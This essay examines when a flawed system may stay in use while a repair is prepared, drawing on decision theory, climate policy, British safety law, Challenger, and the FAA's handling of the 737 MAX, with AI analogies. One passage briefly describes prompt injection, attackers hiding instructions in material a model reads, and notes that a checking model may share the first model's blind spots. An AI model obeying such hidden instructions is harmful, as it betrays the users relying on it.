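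For an ordinary product, the loss from waiting is easy to overstate. A year's delay usually loses only one year of benefits, and those benefits should be measured against what people would do without the product. The hospital's dietitian wrote good menus before the tool arrived, so the tool's benefit is only the time it saves her. Where no alternative exists, as with the first treatment for a disease, delay can do enormous harm, and waiting for perfection would be cruel.

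LeCun told TIME that printing presses and the internet had also helped people spread falsehoods, and that the benefits were so overwhelming that society might want to live with such risks. He acknowledged that someone who believes the risk is existential has no trade-off to make, though he saw no existential risk in current systems.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out how to weigh waiting against acting when an action can't be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but development is permanent. They showed that if the planner expects to learn more, the expected value of developing now must be large enough to make up for losing the option to decide later. This holds even for a planner who doesn't mind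 risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found the same thing and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A new system would bring benefits worth 10 over its life, of which 2 come in the first year. There is a 0.2 chance that it has a flaw which costs 40 once the system is out, whatever anyone does afterwards. Releasing it now is worth

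10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2

On average, then, release looks worthwhile. Now suppose that a year of study would reveal whether the flaw is there. The developer who waits gives up the first year's 2. It then releases a sound system, worth 8, and drops a flawed one, which is worth nothing. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 8 = 6.4

All of that 6.4 is option value. A developer that waited a year, learned nothing and released anyway would expect benefits of 8 and harm of 8, for a net value of zero.

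The answer changes if the flaw does its damage slowly and the operator can withdraw the system after a year, which limits the loss to 4. The operator earns the first year's 2 in any case. With a chance of 0.8 the other 8 follow, and with a chance of 0.2 it withdraws the system and bears the 4. Releasing now is worth

2 + 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.6

That beats waiting. The system and the odds of a flaw are the same as before, so reversibility alone decides the matter.

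The expected benefit of the later years, 0.8 × 8, is the same in both plans, so it cancels out. The plans differ only in the first year, when releasing now brings a benefit of 2 and an expected harm of 0.2 times the loss before withdrawal. Releasing now is better if that loss is below 10. So even someone who counts all the future benefits has to show that the trial year is worth its own risk, which is close to what the critic demands of present use.

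The example's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that study finds the flaw. If a year of testing finds it with probability d, waiting is worth only 6.4 × d, which is more than the 2 from an irreversible release only if d is above about 0.31. The second is that the operator withdraws the system. If there is only an even chance of that, and the full loss of 40 follows otherwise, releasing now is worth 4.8, less than the 6.4 from waiting. The chance of withdrawal has to be above about 79% for releasing now to be better. Collingridge's point applies here, because an operator is less likely to withdraw a system that people have come to depend on.

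A pilot can help when the developer learns nothing from testing. Suppose the developer releases the system to a tenth of its users for the first year, and both the benefit and the harm fall to a tenth.

| Decision | Value if sound (chance 0.8) | Value if flawed (chance 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, harm irreversible | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait a year, study reveals any flaw | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
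| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 8 | −32 | 0 |
| Release now, withdraw after a year if flawed | 10 | −2 | 7.6 |
| Pilot with a tenth of users, harm also a tenth | 8.2 | −3.8 | 5.8 |
| Pilot with a tenth of users, harm not reduced | 8.2 | −39.8 | −1.4 |

The last row covers hazards that a single user can trigger, such as someone making a weapon with the system's help. A pilot has fewer users, which makes such an event less likely but no less severe, so a pilot may fall anywhere between the last two rows. In the worst case, the pilot is not worth the risk, and the developer would do better to drop the system.

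### The dispute about when to cut emissions

Climate policy is the best-developed precedent for this argument. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, compared different routes to the same final concentration of carbon dioxide. In earlier scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, emissions fell below their expected path almost at once. In theirs, emissions followed that path for some years and then fell more steeply. They expected this to be cheaper because companies could replace power stations when they wore out instead of scrapping them early, low-carbon technology would improve, and money invested in the meantime would grow. They added that this did not justify doing nothing. Research had to start, power stations built in the meantime would still be running when the steep cuts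 came, and the later route brought somewhat more warming along the way.

The economist Michael Grubb replied in *Technologies, energy systems and the timing of CO2 emissions abatement* (1997) that much of the improvement that makes technology cheaper comes from building and selling it, not just from the passage of time. Countries that postpone cuts therefore also postpone the cheap technology they are waiting for. Meanwhile, they keep building coal plants that last for decades. Nobody knew what concentration of CO2 was safe, and if the safe level turned out to be low, the countries that had waited would have to cut emissions at a ruinous pace.

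Later events partly supported both sides. Solar panels became far cheaper, so emissions cuts cost less today than they would have in 1996. But much of the price drop came after Germany, China and other countries paid for panels on a large scale while they were still expensive. An AI developer that puts off a repair until better methods exist is in a similar position, because someone has to develop those methods, and they may come late if every developer waits.

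By 2016 the argument had moved to carbon removal, which did not yet exist at anything near the necessary scale. In *The trouble with negative emissions*, Anderson and Peters (2016) pointed out that most scenarios for keeping warming below 2°C relied on later removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, mainly by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the gas. They called this reliance "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because if removal failed, later generations would have to live with warming that earlier emissions cuts could have prevented. They wanted research on removal to continue, but they also wanted governments to plan emissions cuts on the premise that it would not work at scale.

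That rule is stricter than the expected-harm formula, which would give carbon removal partial credit based on its chance of success. The strictness makes sense if failure would be irreversible and harm people who had no say. The rule is too strict when a repair is nearly finished or the harm is easy to compensate.

Carbon dioxide also differs from many software faults because it accumulates. The gas emitted during a year of delay keeps warming the planet for centuries, whereas the recipe tool stops adding wrong ingredients once the hospital installs a working fix. But some AI flaws do lasting damage too. If a coding assistant writes security holes into other companies' programs, those holes remain after the assistant has improved, so each month of delay leaves more of them to repair.

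### When waiting is defensible

A hospital has a sound case for keeping the recipe tool while the maker repairs it if, with the dietitian's checks in place, this year's benefits exceed this year's expected harm, both measured against the menus it would otherwise use. It also has to be able to spot a bad outcome and stop in time, which means keeping the old menus and someone who can cook from them. The faults that staff find must reach engineers who are working on the repair, or nobody will learn from the year of use. The hospital should extend the tool to more patients only as the evidence supports it. It should also decide beforehand what would make it stop, including a missed repair date, because otherwise the maker could keep the tool in use indefinitely by renewing its promise each year.

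The maker can defend postponing the repair itself when nobody is using the tool, or when the harm in the meantime is smaller than the saving and does not fall on the patients. In either case, better methods must also be likely to arrive without the maker's help, and early enough to leave time for every stage of the repair work.

Postponing a system's release makes sense when researchers can find the flaw without public use and the benefits lost during a year's delay are worth less than the harm avoided. If an error could not be undone, a successful first year is poor evidence of safety, and withdrawing the system after the error would not help. Developers then have the strongest reason to delay release while they keep working on the fix, unless the delay itself exposes people to a danger at least as bad.

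## How do safety engineers judge a system with a known flaw and no repair?

Engineers faced this question long before AI. Boilers burst and mine roofs fell while engineers were still designing better boilers and roof supports. Over about 150 years, the people responsible developed habits, and later laws, for running equipment with known flaws. Under these practices, a planned repair doesn't count as a safety measure until it exists.

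### What counts towards safety

Möller and Hansson's *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) lists 24 principles from the engineering literature in four groups. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it, for example by using fireproof material instead of keeping flammable material cool. Safety reserves are extra strength, such as a bridge's capacity to carry twice the heaviest load expected. Safe failure means a system does little harm when something goes wrong. For example, a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Procedural safeguards are things people do, such as training, maintenance and inspection.

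All four have equivalents in the hospital kitchen. The tool could choose only from recipes the staff have already tested, so it couldn't add an ingredient. The kitchen could leave common allergens out of every meal, even for patients with no known allergy. The tool could refuse to print a recipe if it couldn't match an ingredient against the allergy list. The dietitian could also check each dish.

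An inspector can check any of these measures today. She can calculate the bridge's strength, let go of the handle to see whether the train stops, and ask whether the dietitian was on duty last Sunday. A handle that the railway has ordered but not installed can't stop a train. Engineers do make forecasts when they set a safety reserve, but they are guessing what loads the existing bridge will have to carry.

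Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains why engineers add safety reserves even when their calculations show no need for them. He distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A reserve covers heavy loads and weak materials, which engineers can often describe with probabilities. It also covers human error, unforeseen kinds of failure, and mistakes in the engineers' theory, because no calculation can properly correct for the chance that it is wrong.

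Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. In his example, an analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at more than $1 billion for each life saved, and that money could save far more people elsewhere. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. This is persuasive for lifeboats, but the same reasoning could justify any number of further precautions, and Hansson doesn't say when to stop adding them.

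Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system in use, not of its parts. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. No part had broken, but investigators concluded that the software had probably treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early. People can also cancel out the gain from a better part. Hansson mentions that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

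### What the law requires when no remedy exists

British law answers the question that Hansson leaves open. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase whose meaning comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a rockfall in a mine. An employer may leave out a precaution only by proving that the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, not just somewhat more than the precaution is worth.

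The law cannot make an owner install something that nobody has invented, so his duty applies to whatever he can do now, such as adding a guard, cutting the hours of use or stopping work. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors to compare each option with "the present situation". The cost of a temporary shutdown counts as part of the sacrifice, so a known flaw doesn't automatically require closing a factory. The owner's ability to pay doesn't count. If several options pass the test, he must choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk.

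The law therefore permits some risk, and it may permit more in an old plant than in a new one, because adding a safeguard later costs more and can itself be dangerous. The European Commission thought this too lenient and sued Britain over the qualified wording, but lost in 2007. HSE had defended the wording by pointing out that some other countries write the duty in absolute terms and then let their courts apply it flexibly.

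The standard also rises over time, since new technology may make a better safeguard reasonably practicable. The owner has no duty to install a fix that has only been announced, but may have to install it soon after it becomes available.

A promise can still influence the calculation, because it shortens the period in which an interim measure would be useful. Suppose an automatic ingredient checker costs 100 to install and would prevent harm worth 40 a year for five years. With no fix in prospect, its benefit is 200, and the hospitals should clearly buy it. If they treat a fix due in one year as certain and perfect, the benefit falls to 40, and they might argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. With the more realistic odds used earlier (an 80% chance of arrival and 90% effectiveness), the expected benefit is

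40 + 160 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 84.8

This assumes that the checker would catch the same share of whatever errors remain. A cost of 100 is not grossly disproportionate to 84.8, so the hospitals should still buy the checker. HSE has set no figure for gross disproportion, but the ratio of cost to benefit has to be larger when the risk is larger.

### Where a promised fix belongs in a safety case

A safety case covers a particular system in a particular use, so its evidence has to concern the version people are using. The hospital can include the corrected recipe tool as a plan, but the plan is not evidence that today's meals are safe. The plan should give a date, name the person responsible, describe the measures that will apply until then, and state what the hospital will do if it misses the date. To check whether a safety case relies on the promised fix, a reviewer can delete every sentence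 about the new version and see whether the rest still supports the conclusion.

The interim measures need their own evidence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation prefers engineered safeguards to instructions for staff. It accepts instructions where an engineered safeguard isn't reasonably practicable, but the safety case has to justify the choice. Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, airlines relied on this kind of measure, an emergency procedure for pilots. The hospital would have to show that an engineered safeguard isn't reasonably practicable and that the dietitian catches the errors.

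A safety case can also be inadequate. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the contractor's safety case had left many hazards open, often with only a vague recommendation of further work. People had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, has an appendix on what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. Leveson is wary of safety cases because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

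### Challenger

NASA's decision to keep flying the space shuttle in 1985 is the best-documented case of people using a system with a known flaw while a replacement for the flawed part was on order. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint between segments kept the hot gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the flaw back to a 1977 pressure test. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected the joint to close under pressure, but it opened and loosened the O-rings just when they had to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign as the best long-term fix, but NASA kept the design.

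On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring, although the designers had expected no gas to reach it. A year later, NASA listed the joint that the O-ring sealed among the parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. In March 1983, NASA waived its rule that such a part must have a backup for this joint.

After further damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, an O-ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying. Meanwhile, its own test of the seals was making the damage more likely. Technicians blew gas into the joint, and the pressure made holes in the putty that protected the O-rings from heat. At the lower test pressures, inspectors had found one problem in nine flights in the joints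 between segments. After NASA raised the pressure for those joints to 200 pounds per square inch, they found problems on more than half the flights.

The worst damage before the accident occurred in April 1985, in the joint between a booster and its nozzle. The main O-ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the gas then burned the backup. In July the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the shuttle then couldn't fly until engineers had resolved the problem or shown it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, according to the Commission. The constraint applied only to the nozzle joint, although Thiokol's engineers thought the joints between segments posed the greater risk.

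A repair was under way by then. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Marshall ordered 72 steel segments in July 1985 with an added lip to stop the joint from opening. On 19 August, Marshall and Thiokol managers told NASA headquarters that the long-term changes would come in 27 months and that the existing design was safe to fly until then. The Commission's statement that management never recommended a redesign therefore fits the early years better than it fits the summer of 1985.

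Nine shuttles flew in 1985. At that rate, about twenty more would have flown in the 27 months before the new joint was ready. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Over twenty flights, the engineers' figure gives an 18% chance of at least one loss, and the managers' figure gives a chance of 1 in 5,000. Whether flying during that wait looks reckless or sensible depends on which estimate is used.

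In a memo on 31 July, Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert at Thiokol, wrote that the company had "mistakenly accepted" the idea of flying without fear while design studies led towards a solution. He warned that people would die if the same failure happened in a joint between segments. His colleague Arnold Thompson wanted thicker O-rings and tighter joints straight away, because some of the better solutions would take years. But Thiokol assigned only five of its 2,500 engineers to the seal team full time. Its contract offered fees of up to 14% of its value for saving money and delivering on time, and up to 1% for safety.

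In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. A Marshall report marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986 because, according to *Power to Explore*, Thiokol had filed a plan to improve the seals. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake. Because of that entry, the constraint didn't come up as an open problem in the review for the next flight. Challenger took off on 28 January with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. A joint between two segments of the right booster failed, and all seven astronauts died.

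### Did the engineers have a margin?

Before the Commission, Mulloy defended the decision to keep flying. Later tests had shown that an O-ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. The worst burn on a joint between segments was 0.053 inches, so he saw a safety margin of about two and a half times. *Power to Explore* adds that most engineers at Marshall and Thiokol thought the joint was safe, and Mulloy did not recall anyone recommending that flights stop until the erosion was eliminated. Robert Ebeling, a member of the seal team, thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he told the Commission that he hadn't said so "to the right people".

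The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the fullest version of this defence in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She came to see the accident as a mistake by people following their organisation's procedures. She had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule, but told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules* that she "had made a tremendous mistake". Engineers would notice a sign of danger, acknowledge it officially, study it and accept the risk, and then the shuttle flew. The next time, they compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, she writes that the dominant belief among the managers and engineers closest to the problem was that the joints were "an acceptable risk".

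Vaughan is convincing about motives, but her account makes promised fixes look more dangerous, because it means careful people can convince themselves to wait a long time without breaking a rule. The safety margin was also weaker than it looked. Thiokol had calculated it from a theory of how the joint worked, so it gave little protection if the theory was wrong, and guarding against such errors is one of the main purposes of a safety margin. Feynman compared the joint to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its designers intended the beam not to crack at all.

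NASA's managers flew because they thought the old joint was good enough, not because a new one was on order. The planned repair still did harm, because it became a reason to stop tracking the fault in the paperwork. NASA also never adopted a simple interim measure, a launch limit based on the temperature of the O-rings. *Power to Explore* reports that Thiokol didn't request one after a cold flight in January 1985 damaged several O-rings, partly because it regarded such weather as very rare. The Commission found O-ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. Nobody had made that comparison before the launch. Engineers did warn about the cold, but in practice they had to prove that flying was unsafe, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they didn't have enough data to persuade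 the managers.

Chris Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, drew the strictest lesson in 1991, when he said that nobody should ever fly with a known problem. British law doesn't go that far, and airlines couldn't operate under his rule. One disaster can't show that it is always wrong to keep operating while waiting for a repair, and we remember this one because it ended badly. But NASA could have recognised the weaknesses in its reasoning before the flight.

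### Do these standards fit AI?

AI systems that learn from data pose problems for safety engineers that joints and bridges don't. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the main safety standard for car electronics, found that parts of it don't suit machine learning, and recommended adapting it. The standard assumes that engineers can fully specify what the software must do, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

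Failure rates are also hard to establish. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than American drivers do. A major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete. A language model may also face attackers who hide instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. They will look for whatever wording works, so an average failure rate may reveal little about the danger. Safeguards may not be independent, because a second model that checks the first may have learned from similar data and miss the same errors.

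Some people conclude that traditional standards require proof that AI can't supply and would keep useful systems off the market. A 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves offers serious support for this view. In nearly all the futures they modelled, more people survived if self-driving cars were allowed on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver than if they were held back until nearly perfect. But Kalra and Groves assumed that the first cars would already be safer than the drivers they replaced. British inspectors make much the same comparison when they start from the present situation, so the study supports an argument against demanding perfection, not against engineering standards as such.

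Others think that the missing specifications and failure rates strengthen the case for caution. Hansson had already noted that the probability of unexpected failures in complex new software is hard to estimate, and he thought extra barriers were most important where probabilities are unreliable. Yampolskiy goes further and doubts that complex software can be made safe enough even in principle. If he is right about a particular product, the standard still applies to that product, which doesn't meet it.

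Recent work mostly tries to adapt the old methods to AI. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and colleagues at the University of York argue that a safety case for a general-purpose model should still cover the whole system and the setting in which people use it. AI developers have begun to draft safety cases, and Mylius (2025) applied Leveson's method of hazard analysis to a published sketch of one. He found possible causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. This was a test on paper, so it doesn't show that the method prevents accidents.

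Not all four groups of principles require a known failure rate. Kush Varshney of IBM applied them to machine learning in 2016. His example of safe failure was a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person. This works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty, and a language model that states falsehoods fluently often can't. A hospital that doesn't trust its recipe tool to detect its own mistakes can still restrict it to recipes that the staff have tested. This removes the hazard of stray ingredients even if nobody knows how often the tool would have added them.

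## How long may a system stay in use while its repair is prepared?

Airlines legally fly aircraft with known faults every day. When a minor part breaks, an American airline can often keep the aircraft in service for a fixed number of days, commonly three, ten or 120 depending on the part. A design flaw is harder to handle because every aircraft of that type has it and mechanics may have no better part to install. Regulators usually let the type keep flying while the manufacturer prepares a repair, and try to limit the likely harm in the meantime.

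Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) use the agency's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, first published in 2011, to work out how long large aircraft may stay in use while a repair is prepared. MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts, reported that the FAA had drafted a replacement in *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft keeps the main measures of the 2011 edition.

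### A limit in expected deaths

The FAA measures a flaw in two ways. Fleet risk is the number of deaths to expect among all the affected aircraft over a given period. For a part that fails at a steady rate, engineers multiply

failures per flight hour × flight hours per day × number of aircraft × days × chance that a failure causes a crash × deaths per crash

If the period is the wait for a repair, the result is the interim risk, the first term of the expected-harm formula. Individual risk is one passenger's chance of dying per flight hour. It doesn't depend on the number of aircraft, so it is useful when a flaw makes a few aircraft very dangerous. Ten such aircraft might add little to the expected number of deaths, but each passenger on one of them would still face a high risk.

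Suppose a valve fails once in a million flight hours. The type has 400 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, and one failure in 100 causes a crash that kills all 150 people on board. (These are invented numbers.) The expected number of deaths is

0.000001 × 10 × 400 × 0.01 × 150 = 0.006 a day

While a repair is being prepared, the FAA's usual guideline is a maximum of 3 expected deaths. "Management time" is the number of days until total expected deaths reach 3. Here, at 0.006 expected deaths per day, it is 3 ÷ 0.006, or 500 days. If one failure in ten caused a crash, it would be 50 days.

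For an aircraft with 150 people on board, the FAA's guideline of 3 expected deaths means a 1 in 50 (0.02) chance of one crash that kills everybody, rather than a forecast that three people will die. For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, the FAA uses the 0.02 figure directly, so a small aircraft can't keep flying longer with a flaw just because each crash would kill fewer people.

The 500 days start when an FAA review board decides that a repair must be compulsory, and they cover designing the repair, writing the rule, making the parts and fitting them. Aircraft stop adding to the risk once they are repaired, so if airlines work through the fleet at a steady pace, only half of the fitting period counts. A repair that takes 300 days to design and approve and another 400 to fit therefore uses 300 + 200 = 500 days, the most the guideline allows. If the manufacturer then announces a delay,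 the extra days count toward the same limit, so renewing the promise every year doesn't give it more time, though the board can agree to exceed the guideline.

A growing fleet uses up the allowance faster. If the manufacturer delivers one more aircraft with the faulty valve every day, the allowance lasts about 348 days instead of 500.

An interim measure can extend the time allowed for a repair. The more dangerous version of the valve has a limit of 50 days. Suppose that from day 20 pilots follow a new procedure that prevents four crashes in five. The first 20 days account for 1.2 of the 3 expected deaths. At the lower crash rate, the remaining 1.8 would take another 150 days, so the limit becomes 170 days. If the procedure prevents only half the crashes, the limit is 80 days. The FAA tells its engineers to include the effect of an interim measure when they work out how long the final repair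 may take, so overestimating that effect gives the manufacturer too much time.

Individual risk has separate limits. A chance of death above 1 in 10 million per flight hour suggests that a flaw needs correcting. Above 1 in a million, the FAA advises its staff to consider urgent action and to keep passenger flights to a minimum. Above 1 in 100,000, the aircraft should not carry paying passengers "for any period", however soon the repair is due.

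None of these figures is binding, so FAA managers may act sooner or allow longer. Management time is mainly a planning tool. But the FAA describes the 3 deaths as the maximum acceptable risk, "not a target value", and wants each flaw corrected as soon as is reasonably practical. A repair that airlines could finish in 60 days shouldn't take 500, because a fleet can have many flaws at once. Fifty flaws, each at its limit, would add up to one expected crash.

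### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the plane handled, and added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

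On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive about what pilots should do if the aircraft pushed its own nose down. The directive did not mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019). It was an interim measure, because the FAA had already decided that the permanent fix would be a design change. Later that month, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the new software would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

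That remark appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report also describes the TARAM analysis that the FAA prepared on 3 December. The analysis predicted that if nobody corrected MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying.

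Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between October and March, which brought the fleet to 387. One went to Ethiopian Airlines in November. On 10 March 2019 it crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, following another false sensor reading, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, nearly two years after the official estimated that the repair would take six weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because some of that time was spent correcting other problems that investigators found during the grounding.

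### Why waiting could look tolerable

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said he didn't know why the FAA hadn't grounded the MAX after its analysis. The analysis estimated fifteen crashes over decades if nobody corrected the software, but the FAA never planned to leave it uncorrected for that long. The important figure for the December 2018 decision was the risk between then and July.

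That risk would have looked small, according to a rough calculation that is not the FAA's own. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft that each fly for 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Three hundred aircraft flying for eight months is 200 aircraft-years, so the expected number of crashes is 200 ÷ 9,600, or about 0.02. At roughly 190 deaths per crash, that is about 4 expected deaths.

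The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure uses a lifetime of 30 years, but Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45, and The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives 30 to 40. With 45 years, the rough estimate falls to about 2.7 deaths. These accounts may be describing different things, because under TARAM engineers can multiply either the total number of aircraft by their average life or the average number in service by the time until the last one retires. FlightGlobal described the 4,800 as the number that would fly over the whole programme, which fits better with an average life of 30 years.

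The estimate also depends on deliveries, which were adding about 30 aircraft a month to the fleet. At that pace, the average fleet size up to July would have been nearer 400 than 300, which raises the estimate to about 5 deaths.

On any of these figures, the interim risk was close to the guideline of 3. Individual risk would have looked even less alarming: if each aircraft flew ten hours a day, the flaw added about a 3 in 100 million chance of dying per flight hour for each passenger, which is below all three of the FAA's limits. An official who trusted the analysis could have concluded that the schedule was slightly tight but that there was no emergency.

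The 2025 draft has a stricter guideline that would have applied here. If a repair is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight, the initial response should keep the risk to no more than 1 expected death. Counting from 3 December, 300 aircraft would have reached 1 expected death at the start of February 2019, about five weeks before the Ethiopian crash, and 3 in early June. So even with the FAA's optimistic inputs, the stricter guideline would have required a faster repair or a better interim measure.

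### The wrong input

The FAA's analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. DeFazio told a hearing that crews would have had to react properly within ten seconds, amid a "cacophony" of alarms and alerts (Polek, 2019, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*).

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. FAA guidance supposes that pilots react in four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the same failure in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing the finding with the FAA, so the engineers who prepared the analysis may never have seen it.

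They did know what had happened in service. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same failure in the same aircraft and landed safely. By December, then, one of the two crews known to have faced it had crashed. After the Ethiopian accident it was two out of three. Because TARAM multiplies its inputs together, an error in this one carries straight through to the result. With 300 aircraft and a wait of eight months, the rough calculation gives:

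| Crews who fail to recover | Expected crashes | Expected deaths | Days until 3 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 4 | 181 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 18 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.4 | 269 | 3 |

Three crews are far too few to establish a rate, and the true rate may be much lower than two in three. But even a much lower rate could have left the FAA only a few weeks.

A simple check would have revealed the problem. In the 2025 draft, the FAA tells engineers always to check whether their assumed failure rate and crash probability, applied to the flying already done, give roughly the number of accidents that happened. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the MAX had been in service for 17 months and airlines had about 240 of them. If deliveries had been steady, the fleet had flown about 170 aircraft-years. At one crash in every 9,600 aircraft-years, the expected number of crashes by then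 was less than 0.02, but one had happened.

At a rate of one crash per 170 aircraft-years, we would expect 1.2 more crashes in the next 200 aircraft-years. That estimate is probably too high, because the FAA did the analysis only because there had been a crash, and the Lion Air pilots didn't have the directive. But even if the directive had prevented 90% of crashes, the expected death toll before July would have been about 23.

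The argument for waiting therefore depended mostly on the directive, which relied on people following instructions under stress. The FAA had no test showing that ordinary airline crews would recover in time. Airlines train pilots in simulators, so they could have tested this in December by putting a few dozen crews through the failure.

Boeing could also have stopped deliveries, a measure that did not depend on pilots. Keeping the fleet at about 240 aircraft would have cut exposure between the two crashes by roughly a quarter.

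### The FAA's defence

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, defended the decision at a House hearing that December. He said that "immediate aggressive action was being taken" after the Lion Air crash, referring to the directive. He also said that the FAA hadn't known the root cause at the time and that no number of accidents is acceptable.

The second point is hard to accept. Dickson later wrote to DeFazio that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had settled on a design change by the time it issued the directive. Investigators needed another year to complete their account of the accident, but the FAA already knew enough to identify the part that needed repair.

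Ali Bahrami, the FAA's senior safety official, gave a different defence. He told committee staff that the cockpit's design philosophy treats pilots as part of the system and relies on them to do certain things. When they asked whether he had decided that the changes to MCAS could wait, he said, "Yes, we did." Regulators have to count on pilots to handle many failures, because no airline could operate otherwise, but pilots are a safeguard only against failures they can recognise and correct in time. The Lion Air crew had not known that MCAS existed, and the accident was evidence that a trained crew might not manage.

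The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA and Boeing had gambled with public safety. Sam Graves, its senior Republican, warned at the hearing that the investigation would be incomplete until the committee heard from the officials in charge when the FAA certified the MAX. His objection concerned who was to blame for the original design, so it doesn't affect the figures in the December analysis, which the FAA itself handed over.

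Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details of that analysis. The FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials had known about it, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether its leaders considered the prediction and accepted the risk, or never saw it.

### What the National Academies found

Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM in 2020, and the National Academies published it in 2022 as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology*. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the expert committee, so the committee reviewed the method in general and couldn't determine exactly what went wrong in December 2018.

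The committee found TARAM's basic approach reasonable, including its definitions of risk and its practice of tracing a flaw through each step to a crash. It observed that "the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service". Its criticisms were mostly about the inputs and the people using them. The FAA had not updated the handbook in a decade, had based its guidelines on accident data from 2002 to 2006, and had only one recognised expert on TARAM left.

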